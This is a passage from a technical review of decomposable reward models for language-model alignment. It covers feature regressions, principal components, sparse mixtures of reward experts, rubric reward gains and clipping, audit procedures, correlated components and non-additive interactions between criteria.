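P(A preferred) = σ(α + βⱼ zⱼ + γ ℓ)

σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model, zⱼ is the value of feature j, and ℓ is the difference in length between the answers. Including ℓ keeps a feature from getting credit just because it tends to appear in longer answers. They also fitted a regression to all the features together, which gives an additive model that predicts preferences less accurately than an ordinary reward model. The additive model can only compare two answers, so a developer training a policy with it would have to supply a second answer for comparison.

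The embeddings cover only the answers, because adding the prompt did not improve the predictions. The weights therefore can't reflect whether a topic is relevant to the question. Movva and colleagues looked at the answers behind the sustainability result and found that raters seemed to dislike sustainability where it had nothing to do with the question. A reward with a fixed negative weight on sustainability would also lower the score of a good answer about recycling.

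Features like these can also help a developer who keeps an ordinary reward model. Movva and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the largest values of the refusal feature, where users had often preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2 right, below the 25% expected from guessing. The same model trained on the corrected data got 46.2% right, with no clear loss on the other questions.

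They also changed a weight for individual raters. Most raters in Community Alignment preferred bullet points to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Fitting a personal weight for this feature from up to 16 of a rater's conversations improved predictions of that rater's other choices by only about 1%. But a developer can describe and limit this kind of change, for example by adapting to a user's taste in formatting while leaving every political feature alone.

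### Principal components

Luo and colleagues found their components without training a network. They took a reward model's internal states for the chosen and the rejected answer in each pair, subtracted one from the other, and applied principal component analysis to the differences. This standard technique finds the direction in which the data vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. Each direction wᵢ acts as a small reward model, and the full reward is

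R(x, y) = Σᵢ kᵢ (wᵢ · φ(x, y))

where φ(x, y) is the internal state and kᵢ is a weight. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model yields 4,096 such components.

To justify this, Luo and colleagues showed that, when score differences are small, the best direction for a Bradley-Terry model approximately satisfies the equation that defines a principal component. But the components are computed from the average of zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the two states, and this average stays the same if the chosen and rejected answers are swapped. The directions therefore show how answers differ, but not which answers people preferred. Their signs are also arbitrary, so a builder has to consider both each direction and its opposite. The builder uses people's choices to set the weights. Luo and colleagues gave more weight to the components that best predicted a new user's choices in a small sample.

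The researchers identified each component by the test category it did best on. With a 2-billion-parameter model, component 9 was right on 96% of comparisons about humor, against 69% for an ordinary reward model built on the same network. It was the best of 100 components on a category that may have had fewer than 100 examples, so luck probably raised its score, but guessing alone would almost never reach 96%. Component 9 was also one of the two best on user-friendliness, so neither "humor" nor "user-friendliness" adequately describes it.

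Principal components are generally hard to name, because nothing in how they are computed makes them likely to match human concepts. When Movva and colleagues applied the same naming procedure to principal components of their embedding differences, only 4.9 of 32 got a reliable name.

### Mixtures of reward experts

In a mixture of experts, people's choices shape the components themselves. The reward is

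R(x, y) = Σₖ πₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y)

where rₖ is the score from expert k and πₖ(x) is the weight that a router gives that expert for prompt x. ArmoRM has the same form, but its builders trained each component on ratings for a named attribute. Here, the training data show only which answer won, and the builder hopes that the experts will divide the work in some sensible way.

Shen and colleagues proposed such a mixture because people want different things. They proved that if the data combine groups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model will keep some error no matter how large it is. They train the experts and the router together by minimizing

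−log Σₖ πₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y_chosen) − rₖ(x, y_rejected))

They also add a penalty to keep one expert from getting most of the weight. The penalty is smallest when all the experts get equal weight on every prompt, so it also pushes against varying the weights from prompt to prompt.

Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, checked what the experts in such models learn. An ordinary mixture without the penalty also gave its experts nearly equal weights on every prompt, and the experts tended to score the same answers highest. If every expert has the same weight and ranks answers the same way, the mixture is effectively one reward model copied several times, and breaking down its score explains nothing.

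They kept the architecture and the data, and added three terms to the training loss:

| Term | What training minimizes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse routing | The average of H(π(x)) / log K | Each prompt goes mainly to one expert or a few |
| Balanced use | −H(π̄) / log K | All the experts get used across a batch of prompts |
| Decorrelated experts | The average of corr(Δᵢ, Δⱼ)² over pairs of experts | The experts disagree about which answers are better |

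H is entropy, which is 0 when one expert has all the weight and log K when all K experts have equal weight. π̄ is the average of the router's weights over the batch, and Δₖ is expert k's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected answer.

With two experts, the router has to send about half the prompts to each to satisfy both the balance and sparsity terms, so it has to learn some way to divide them. Giving each expert a weight of 0.5 on every prompt would fail the sparsity term, and sending every prompt to expert 1 would fail the balance term.

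The controlled test used Stanford Human Preferences, a collection of Reddit questions with pairs of replies, where upvotes show which reply people preferred. Wang, Mu and colleagues grouped the forums into four categories: academic, professional, cooking and fiction. They trained mixtures of five experts without category labels, then labelled each expert with the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight.

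Expert purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to its labelled category. Specialization is the expert's accuracy on that category minus the average accuracy of all five experts on the same category.

| | Ordinary mixture | Mixture of Shen and colleagues | Sparse mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing entropy (1 = equal weights) | 0.996 | 1.000 | 0.157 |
| Average correlation between experts | 0.594 | 0.525 | 0.010 |
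| Categories with at least one expert | 67% | 42% | 100% |
| Expert purity | 60.8% | 50.3% | 84.8% |
| Specialization, in points | −0.43 | 0.24 | 5.56 |

For a question about crushing garlic before cooking, the sparse mixture gave most of the weight (0.877) to its cooking expert and the rest to an academic expert. The academic expert's share is reasonable because the user asked about a chemical reaction. The sparse mixture's overall accuracy was two to three points below that of the other mixtures.

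Purity can be misleading without the other figures. Academic questions make up 41% of the test set, so an expert labelled "academic" would score about 41% by chance. In one run with a stronger sparsity term, purity rose to 92% even though the router had sent almost every prompt to the same expert. Purity depends only on the order of an expert's prompts, so an expert with almost no influence on the reward can still score well.

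The same runs show why the model needs all three terms. With only the sparsity term, the router sent everything to one expert. With only the balance term, it went back to equal weights. With both of these but not the third, it divided the prompts among the experts, but their outputs were still correlated (0.78 on average) and specialization was close to zero.

### Steering and personalizing a mixture

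Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether changing an expert's weight has the expected effect, using a dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal. Each pair of answers in it comes with two criteria, such as clarity and creativity, that favor opposite answers. For each criterion, they raised the weight of the expert that the router associated with it most strongly. With full weight on that expert, the sparse mixture corrected more than 60% of the choices that it got wrong with the expert removed. Averaged over several weights, its correction rate was 4.2 points higher than that of the best alternative. Raising the weight of a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so only part of the effect comes from picking the right expert, and the rest comes from having experts that disagree.

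The personalization test used mixtures of 20 experts trained on general preference data. For each of seven criteria, Wang, Mu and colleagues froze the experts and used 50 examples to adjust the router, giving more weight to the experts that had predicted those examples well. The sparse mixture gained 25.81 points, reaching 72.1% accuracy, while the ordinary mixture gained 9.57 points, reaching 53.5%. ArmoRM gained only 0.63 points, probably in part because none of its 19 objectives resembles humor or storytelling, two of the criteria.

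The size of the advantage depends on the training data. When the mixtures were trained on LMArena votes instead, the sparse mixture gained 21.8 points and the ordinary one 16.4, but they finished almost level, at 79.2% and 78.7%. Specialized experts seem to help most when the new user's taste is far from the original raters' preferences.

### What a component's name is worth

Editing the wording of a rubric criterion changes the reward because it changes what the judge looks for, but renaming a learned component leaves the reward the same. The name is a language model's hypothesis from a few examples, such as five pairs of answers in WIMHF or 20 prompts in the 20-expert mixture. Those examples come from the top of the component's range, and weaker activations may follow another pattern. Movva and colleagues call their descriptions "only a starting point" and recommend reading examples from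 across the range.

An expert's name can also describe the prompts it receives rather than how it judges the answers. One expert in the sparse mixture has the description "asks to solve a competitive mathematics problem". As the same team points out in *Beyond Routing Weights* (2026), an auditor can't learn from this what the expert rewards in an answer. It might be correct results, long derivations or neat formatting.

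In one run of the Reddit test, for example, the expert labelled "fiction" was the most accurate of the five on fiction, but also on academic and professional questions. A developer who relied on the label and reduced this expert's weight on academic questions would have reduced the influence of the most accurate expert on those questions.

Experts with similar names can also duplicate each other. Three of the 20 experts have descriptions about harmful or illegal requests, and the router's weights for two of them correlate at 0.96. To change how the model handles such requests, a developer would need to find and adjust all three.

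One way to make a component's name more dependable is to have a language model score answers using the name as its instruction. *Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) does this with components that still come from the data. It had GPT-4o propose features by comparing texts from a preference dataset, and kept the ones that best helped another language model predict the texts. GPT-4 then scored answers on each feature, as in the prompted-feature method of Go and colleagues. With 14 features, the resulting preference model matched the one built from Go and colleagues' 14 handwritten features on Reddit data, and did somewhat worse on a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant.

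## Checking what each component contributes to the score

Once the components have names and weights, an auditor may be tempted to read the weights and stop there. But a weight only gives the change in reward for each point of a component's score, and says nothing about how many points that score usually moves. A component that scores nearly every answer the same has little effect on which answer wins, however large its weight. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the outcome depends on

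R(A) − R(B) = Σᵢ wᵢ (sᵢ(A) − sᵢ(B))

Each term is one component's contribution to the decision. In the kettle example, answer A scored higher on correctness, the component with the largest weight, but still lost.

### Equal weights with unequal effects

The simplest rubric rewards use scores of 1 and 0, so answers often tie. Many systems therefore take a finer score from the judge's probabilities. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such score, the log of the judge's probability for "Yes" minus the log of its probability for "No". The score is positive when the judge rates the answer as meeting the criterion, and further from zero when the judge is more confident.

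Judges are more confident about some criteria than others. Suppose a rubric for a question about a medicine has two criteria with equal weights:

| Criterion | Weight | Average score if met | Average score if not met | Gain | Effective weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the dose in milligrams | 0.5 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 10 |
| Explains the risks clearly | 0.5 | 1 | −3 | 4 | 2 |

Fan and colleagues call the difference between the two averages the criterion's reward gain. An answer that states the dose but doesn't explain the risks typically scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−3) = 3.5. An answer that explains the risks but leaves out the dose typically scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 1 = −4.5. The first answer scores 8 points higher even though the two criteria have equal weights.

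To see where the effective weight comes from, write the judge's score on criterion k as

Dₖ = aₖ + Δₖ Yₖ + εₖ

Yₖ is 1 if the answer really meets the criterion and 0 if not. aₖ is the average score of answers that fail it, Δₖ is the gain in average score from meeting it, and εₖ is the amount by which this score differs from the typical one. aₖ cancels when we compare the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Apart from the noise in εₖ, meeting the criterion therefore raises the reward by wₖΔₖ, not wₖ.

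A yes-or-no criterion also has a gain, which is 1 minus the judge's false-accept rate minus its false-reject rate. If the judge passes 95% of the answers that meet a criterion and 5% of those that don't, the average scores are 0.95 and 0.05, and the gain is 0.90. If the rates for another criterion are 80% and 50%, its gain is 0.30, so it has a third of the influence at the same weight. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) recommends reporting the false-accept and false-reject rates for each line of a checklist, which would also let readers work out the effective weights.

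The differences are large in practice. Fan and colleagues measured gains on PointRubric, a dataset that records whether each answer really meets each criterion. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, as the judge, the gains averaged 22.0 with a standard deviation of 9.3. For yes-or-no verdicts from the same judge, they averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of 0.37, a wider spread relative to the average.

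PointRubric also comes with official weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. Fan and colleagues used those weights to define the correct ranking, then tested whether a reward with the same weights reproduced that ranking better than one with equal weights. Across two judges and five ways of combining scores, the official weights did better in four of the ten cases, did worse in four and made no difference in two. Even a developer who knows exactly how important each criterion is can't rely on weights to make the reward reflect that importance.

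### How gains affect the ranking

Unequal gains can help or hurt, depending on which answer meets the high-gain criteria. With K equally weighted criteria, Fan and colleagues split the difference in reward between answers i and j into three parts:

Rᵢ − Rⱼ = B + G + E

B = Δ̄ (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / K

G = (1/K) Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(Yᵢₖ − Yⱼₖ)

E = (1/K) Σₖ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ)

S is the number of criteria that an answer meets, and Δ̄ is the average gain. B is what the difference in reward would be if every criterion had the average gain and the judge's scores had no noise. G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the noise.

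Suppose the medicine rubric has a third criterion, also with a gain of 4, so the average gain is 9.33. Answer i meets the two low-gain criteria and answer j meets only the dose criterion. Answer i should win, and B is 9.33 × 1/3 = 3.11 in its favor. But G is (−5.33 − 5.33 − 10.67)/3 = −7.11, so without noise answer i loses by 4.

Fan and colleagues sorted pairs of answers by the sign of G and checked how often the answer that met more criteria got the higher reward. Their second dataset, RubricHub-6, uses prompts from RubricHub and has 16 criteria and six answers for each prompt. A model supplied the labels.

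| Judge and dataset | Correct when G favors the better answer | Correct when G favors the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 99.00% | 86.44% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 98.08% | 94.25% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 97.24% | 75.71% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 98.26% | 89.90% |

The larger judge makes fewer of these errors, but it still makes them mainly where G favors the worse answer. The "better" answer is the one that meets more criteria, so the table shows how well the reward follows its own equal weights, and people might prefer a different answer.

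Fan and colleagues gave every criterion the same gain by subtracting aₖ from each score and dividing by Δₖ, and the reward then ranked answers less accurately. They used the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of prompts for which the reward put all the answers in the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 36.99% to 21.95% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6.

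Equalizing the gains removes G but makes E worse. If the judge's scores on both medicine criteria typically vary by 2 points for no good reason, dividing by the gains turns that into 0.1 for the dose and 0.5 for the risks. The criterion the judge assesses least reliably becomes the noisiest part of the total. Estimation error probably makes this worse, because a gain calculated from only six answers can be small by chance. Unequal gains therefore do some good, by reducing the influence of criteria the judge assesses poorly. A low gain is a reason for an auditor to rewrite the criterion or change the judge, but not to scale up the criterion's scores until its gain matches the others.

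Fan and colleagues propose a remedy called dual-center clipping, which limits extreme scores. For each prompt, it pools the judge's scores for all answers and criteria, then splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster so that the scores are as close as possible to their cluster's median. It raises any score below the low median to that median, lowers any score above the high median to that median, and leaves the rest unchanged. In the two-criterion example, the four scores are −10, −3, 1 and 10. The best split puts the first three in the low cluster, whose median is −3, and 10 in the high one. Clipping raises the −10 to −3, which shrinks the first answer's lead from 8 to 4.5.

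| Judge and dataset | All answers in the right order, raw scores | With clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 77.22% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 85.37% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 42.12% |

Most of these improvements are small. Among the pairs for which Fan and colleagues could calculate G, clipping corrected 74 and made 35 wrong that had been right. In 58 of the 74, G had favored the worse answer. Limiting only the high scores worked about as well, putting 1,004 of 1,964 groups of answers in the right order, compared with 1,007 for the full method. So most of the benefit seems to come from stopping one very confident "yes" from outweighing several others.

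The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing prompts with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. The untrained model scored 43.3 on WritingBench, a test of writing quality. Training on raw scores raised this to 45.8, and training on clipped scores to 52.2, averaged over three runs.

Clipping also makes the reward harder to audit. The limits depend on the other answers in the group, so the same criterion can contribute a different amount to the same answer's reward when those other answers change. Anyone reconstructing a reward later would need the group's two limits as well as the judge's scores.

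### Router weights and contributions

In a mixture of reward experts, the weights change with the prompt, and auditors often use them to decide what each expert does. A high router weight means that the expert's score counts for a lot on that prompt, but the expert may give both answers nearly the same score. In *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution contrast:

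Δcₖ = πₖ(x) · (rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂))

As before, πₖ(x) is the router's weight and rₖ is the expert's score. The sign shows which answer the expert favors.

| Expert | Router weight | Score of answer 1 | Score of answer 2 | Contribution contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 | +0.08 |
| Expert 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | | −0.32 |

Expert 2 has a fifth of the weight, and its preference for answer 2 settles the matter.

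Wang and colleagues compared three ways to choose the examples a language model uses to describe an expert. They trained a mixture of 20 experts on the Reddit preference data and ranked the test pairs for each expert by router weight, by the difference in the expert's scores, and by contribution contrast. They examined the top-ranked pairs at cutoffs from 1% to 10%.

| Pairs chosen by | Expert and full model prefer the same answer | Removing the expert changes the decision |
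|---|---|---|
| Router weight | 77.86% | 8.29% |
| Difference in expert score | 85.59% | 7.51% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.44% | 7.94% |

The lead in the first column partly results from the arithmetic. A large term in a sum pulls the total toward its own sign, so the expert and the full model will tend to agree on pairs where the contribution is large. The second column gives no such advantage, and the three methods are about equal there.

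The descriptions became more useful to an auditor because many now covered what the expert rewards, not only the questions it receives. One description is "Blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies." But on a larger set of general preference data, three of the 20 experts still received the same description, about following a required output format exactly.

### Removing a component

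Removing an expert changed about 8% of decisions on the pairs chosen to show that expert at its most influential, and 1.29% on the general preference data. A low rate can mean that the experts hardly matter, or that several of them score the same answer higher, so removing any one doesn't change the decision.

In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained the mixture without the terms that keep its experts distinct, and the experts became nearly identical. On their top pairs, they agreed with the full model 99.79% of the time, but removing one changed only 0.02% of decisions. Someone who measured only agreement would have considered the experts an excellent set of explanations.

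An auditor can work out how removing a component from a sum affects the decision without running the model again. The decision changes exactly when the component's contribution has the same sign as the total and a larger absolute value. Rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1 doesn't affect the decision, because it multiplies the new total by a positive number. In the two-expert table, removing expert 2 changes the total from −0.32 to +0.08 and reverses the choice, while removing expert 1 does not reverse it.

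Removing components one at a time doesn't show what share of the result each one is responsible for. In the kettle example, answer B won by 0.04, with completeness adding 0.09 to its margin and brevity adding 0.10. Removing either component would have made A the winner, so both were decisive.

This shortcut covers only the final sum. To find out what inside the network produced a component's score, an auditor has to intervene on the network. *reward-lens* (2026) describes a software library for studying the internals of reward models. It reports that when the scores of two production reward models were split linearly among the networks' parts, the size of a part's share did not predict its causal importance.

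### Components that move together

Weights fitted to preferences have a further problem when the components are correlated. Suppose a developer has scored pairs of answers on helpfulness, correctness and length, and wants weights that predict how strongly people prefer the first answer to the second. The table gives the difference between the two answers on each component, then the totals under three sets of weights. Each set gives 0.8 to one component and 0.1 to each of the others.

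| Pair | Helpfulness | Correctness | Length | Total, mostly helpfulness | Total, mostly correctness | Total, mostly length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.00 | 2.07 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.07 |
| 3 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −1.00 | −1.07 | −0.93 |
| 4 | −2.0 | −1.9 | −2.1 | −2.00 | −1.93 | −2.07 |
| 5 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.10 | −0.60 | 1.50 |

If the developer has only pairs like the first four, the three sets of weights are almost impossible to tell apart. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, their predictions for any of these pairs differ by less than three percentage points, which the noise in people's choices would easily hide. A regression would still return one set of weights, but a slightly different sample could produce another.

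In pair 5, the first answer is longer but less correct. The predicted chance that people prefer it is 52% with the weights that favor helpfulness, 35% with those that favor correctness and 82% with those that favor length. The choice of weights matters once answers stop following the old correlation, and training a policy can produce such answers.

The standard error of a component's fitted weight grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that component's variance that the other components predict. This factor can be large with real ratings. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) published ratings of about 21,000 answers. At least three people rated each answer on the same five attributes as in the earlier HelpSteer dataset.

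| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

If a regression includes only helpfulness and correctness, a correlation of 0.943 between them triples the standard error of each weight. A developer would need about nine times as much data to estimate the weights as precisely as if they were uncorrelated. *HelpSteer* (2023) reports that the other four attributes in the older dataset together explained 73% of the variance in helpfulness.

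HelpSteer2 trained two reward models on these ratings and searched for the attribute weights that gave the highest scores on the first version of RewardBench.

| Attribute | Weight, 70-billion-parameter model | Weight, 340-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 |

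(*HelpSteer2* prints the 0.30 as "0, 3", apparently a misprint.) The weight on helpfulness fell by more than half, while no other weight changed by more than 0.08. The larger model's correctness score already carries most of the same information as its helpfulness score, so the lower weight does not mean that the model rewards helpfulness less. When the team trained policies with the smaller reward model, they kept its benchmark weights for helpfulness, correctness and coherence but dropped complexity and verbosity. Training therefore did not apply the penalty on long answers found in the benchmark weights.

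Noisy ratings can also lower a weight. *Poolwise* (2026) measured how reliably a single HelpSteer2 rater matched the others, and found 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.63 for correctness, 0.44 for verbosity and 0.26 for coherence. A small fitted weight on coherence could mean that people don't value it, or that the ratings are too noisy to show that they do. Most answers were also already coherent, with an average rating of 3.64 out of 4, which left little variation to learn from.

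### Where the correlations come from

Some correlation between components is genuine, because a wrong answer is usually less helpful. Some may come from a halo effect, where a rater's overall impression of an answer influences every rating. An auditor can't separate the two using the raw correlations alone. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) describes an audit of language models that scored essays on several traits. The models' trait scores correlated at 0.48 to 0.79, but much of that was because good essays tend to be good in several ways. After a statistical adjustment for this, the median correlation among the models was 0.19 on one set of essays and 0.37 on another. The two human raters' figures were 0.36 and 0.47 on the first set and 0.53 and 0.59 on the second, so the models showed no more halo than people did.

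Developers can reduce the risk by having the judge consider one criterion at a time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used this as the main setting in its experiments for that reason. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that each added dimension creates more ways for the criteria to interfere with one another, so a longer rubric may increase the risk if the judge reads it all at once.

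A more direct test is to damage one quality of an answer on purpose and see which scores fall. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) does this with a reward model that averages five labelled scores, each from 1 to 5. All five come from the same frozen network, as in ArmoRM, but the weights are fixed and equal. The team had a language model edit each of 200 good answers in five ways, each meant to damage a different quality. People checked and corrected the edits so that each one mainly damaged its intended quality. The table shows the average fall in each score.

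| Damaged quality | Accuracy score | Compliance score | Clarity score | Coverage score | Fidelity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Compliance | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Clarity | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Coverage | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.17 |

The intended score falls the most in every row, so the team calls the scores "causally faithful". But making an answer less clear lowered its accuracy score by 0.63, four times as much as making it less accurate did. The clarity edits may have been more severe, so comparisons between rows are uncertain.

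Comparisons within a row don't have that problem. When an edit damaged accuracy, the accuracy score accounted for only 30% of the fall in the total reward. For the other qualities, the intended score's share ranged from 25% to 33%, compared with about 20% if the labels were meaningless. Some of the fall in other scores is legitimate, since an unclear answer may also fail to do what the user asked. Even so, a breakdown of this reward would attribute most of the penalty for a factual error to scores other than accuracy.

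The five scores are not copies of one another, though. The team removed from each score whatever the average of the other four could predict, and did the same to the ratings used in training. The correlation between what remained of each score and what remained of the matching rating was still 0.59 to 0.79.

### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine these checks in the following order, using several answers per prompt from the policy that the reward will train:

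1. **Gains.** Have people label a sample of answers for whether each criterion is really met. For each criterion, subtract the judge's average score on failing answers from its average on satisfying ones, multiply by the weight, and print the result next to the weight. Components without a pass mark, such as a helpfulness rating, have no gain in this sense, so start them at the next step.
2. **Contributions.** For pairs of answers to the same prompt, multiply each weight by the difference in score. Report the average size of each component's contribution, ignoring the sign, and choose examples for naming learned components by this number. Include any hidden terms, such as ArmoRM's correction for verbosity.
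3. **Correlations.** Correlate the score differences between components, and refit any learned weights on random subsamples of the data. If two weights rise and fall at each other's expense, report their combined effect and don't interpret them separately. Damaging one quality at a time, as Wang and colleagues did with ProbeRM, shows whether the scores can still tell the qualities apart.
4. **Removal.** Count how many decisions change when each component's contribution is set to zero, then remove correlated components together. Keep the other weights fixed at first. Refitting them answers another question, namely whether the remaining components could replace the missing one, and with correlated components they often can.

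Only the first step and the damage test need new human work. The rest uses scores that the reward model already produces.

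## What a sum of components cannot express

An additive reward can pass all these checks and still be wrong, because the value of one quality may depend on whether the answer has another. For example, clarity makes an explanation of how to treat a burn more valuable if the treatment is right, but adds nothing and may even do harm if the treatment is wrong.

### A test for interaction

Take two yes-or-no components. Write R(1,1) for the value of an answer that has both, R(1,0) for one that has only the first, R(0,1) for one that has only the second, and R(0,0) for one that has neither, with everything else about the answers equal. The interaction between the two components is

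I = R(1,1) − R(1,0) − R(0,1) + R(0,0)

The interaction between two components is what the second adds when the first is present, minus what it adds when the first is absent. Suppose an answer about burns is worth 10 if it is right and clear, 6 if it is right but unclear, and 0 if it is wrong, whether or not it is clear. Clarity then adds 4 points to a right answer and nothing to a wrong one, so the interaction between correctness and clarity is (10 − 6) − (0 − 0) = 4.

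In an additive reward the interaction is always zero. If b is the contribution of all the other components, and w₁ and w₂ are the two weights, then

I = (b + w₁ + w₂) − (b + w₁) − (b + w₂) + b = 0

No choice of weights changes this. For scores that aren't yes or no, *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (2024) defines an interaction more generally, as a function that no sum of single-feature functions can reproduce. A reward that rises with length up to 300 words and then falls is still additive, because it depends only on length.

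To estimate an interaction, an auditor can write four versions of the same answer and ask people to score them. A constant added to all four scores cancels, so the method also works with an ordinary reward model's scores, which have no fixed zero. But the estimate is noisy, with twice the standard deviation of a single score if the errors in the four scores are independent and equally large.

### The assumption behind an additive score

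Multi-attribute utility theory, the branch of decision theory for choices between several objectives, has long studied when a sum is legitimate. The best-known condition is preferential independence. Grabisch and Labreuche (2016) define it in *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* as the requirement that a preference between two alternatives not depend on the attributes for which both have the same value.

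One example is a school that marks students from 0 to 100 in mathematics, physics and languages, and cares most about science. Two students both have 40 in mathematics. The school may prefer the one with 90 in physics and 60 in languages to the one with 60 in physics and 90 in languages, because a student who is weak in one science should be strong in the other. If both had 80 in mathematics, the school might prefer the student who is better at languages. No sum can reproduce both preferences, because equal marks in mathematics add the same amount to both students' totals and so can't change which total is higher.

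Preferential independence allows some multiplicative formulas as well as sums. A sum needs a stronger condition, additive independence. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (Braziunas and Boutilier, 2012) states this condition in terms of lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with a probability for each. A person must be indifferent between any two lotteries in which each attribute, taken separately, has the same probability of taking each of its values.

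Suppose one lottery gives an answer that is right and clear half the time, and wrong and unclear the other half. A second gives an answer that is right but unclear half the time, and wrong but clear the other half. Both give a right answer half the time and a clear answer half the time. With the values from the burn example, the first lottery averages 5 and the second averages 3. The gap is half the interaction, I, so a person is indifferent between the two lotteries exactly when I = 0.

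A policy is a lottery in this sense because it may produce a different answer each time it is given the same prompt. Two policies get the same average additive reward if each component has the same pass rate under both, even if one policy combines the good qualities in the same answers and the other spreads them across different answers.

The standard way to relax the assumption is the generalized additive independence (GAI) model:

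U(x) = Σ_S u_S(x_S)

Each term may depend on a small group S of attributes instead of just one, and the groups may overlap. A k-additive model limits the groups to at most k attributes. With yes-or-no components, the 2-additive version is

R = Σᵢ vᵢ sᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ vᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where vᵢⱼ is the interaction between components i and j. The burn example fits this formula exactly, with 6 points for correctness, 0 for clarity and 4 for having both.

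Adding interactions between criteria quickly increases the number of weights. A rubric with 13 criteria needs 13 weights in additive form, 91 if every pair also gets a weight, and 8,191 (2¹³ − 1) if every possible group does.

Some interactions involve more than two components, so considering only pairs can miss them. *Robust Ordinal Regression for Subsets Comparisons with Interactions* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with four items worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 points, and a loss of 10 points whenever the first three appear together. Testing the first two items without the third gives an interaction of 0, but testing them with the third gives −10. An auditor should therefore repeat the four-version test with other components present and absent.

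### Interactions that matter in answers

The values in this table are invented, but each row shows an interaction that can occur in real answers. The first row repeats the burn example.

| Kind | Component A | Component B | Both | Only A | Only B | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | Recommends the right treatment | Explains it clearly | 10 | 6 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Prerequisite | Gets the facts right | Uses them as evidence | 10 | 7 | 4 | 4 | +3 |
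| Conditional relevance | Gives medical advice | Says how uncertain the advice is | 8 | 3 | 5 | 5 | +5 |
| Redundancy | Says to call an ambulance | Says to go to the emergency room | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | −6 |
| Excess | Lists rare causes | Lists home remedies | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 | −2 |

A sum of components cannot express a **veto**, where one failure makes the rest of the answer worthless. *V-Rubrics* (2026) describes a rubric reward for questions about images in which a confirmed pitfall cancels the credit for the final answer and for every positive criterion.

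Many rubrics describe a veto in words but implement it as an ordinary weight. Gunjal and colleagues told the model writing their science rubrics that an essential criterion is one whose "omission invalidates the response". One of the resulting rubrics, for a question about whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, gives 5 of its 24 positive points for the right answer, ethanol. An answer that chose benzene could in principle still earn the other 19. With the weights used in training, it could keep up to 81% of the reward, although a careful judge would probably also reject some of its reasoning.

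The same rubric gives 5 points for explaining how polarity affects solubility, so an answer that names the wrong solvent loses as many points as one that names the right solvent but doesn't explain polarity. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, note more generally that a sum of points can give the same reward to different patterns of verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) objects that a weighted sum treats all gains as "mutually compensatory", and uses gates for essential criteria instead.

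When one component is a **prerequisite** for others, its failure cancels only the credit that depends on it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of credit for using evidence, which should shrink when the facts behind it are wrong. The rest of the answer keeps its value, so the table shows 4 points for a prerequisite and 0 for a veto.

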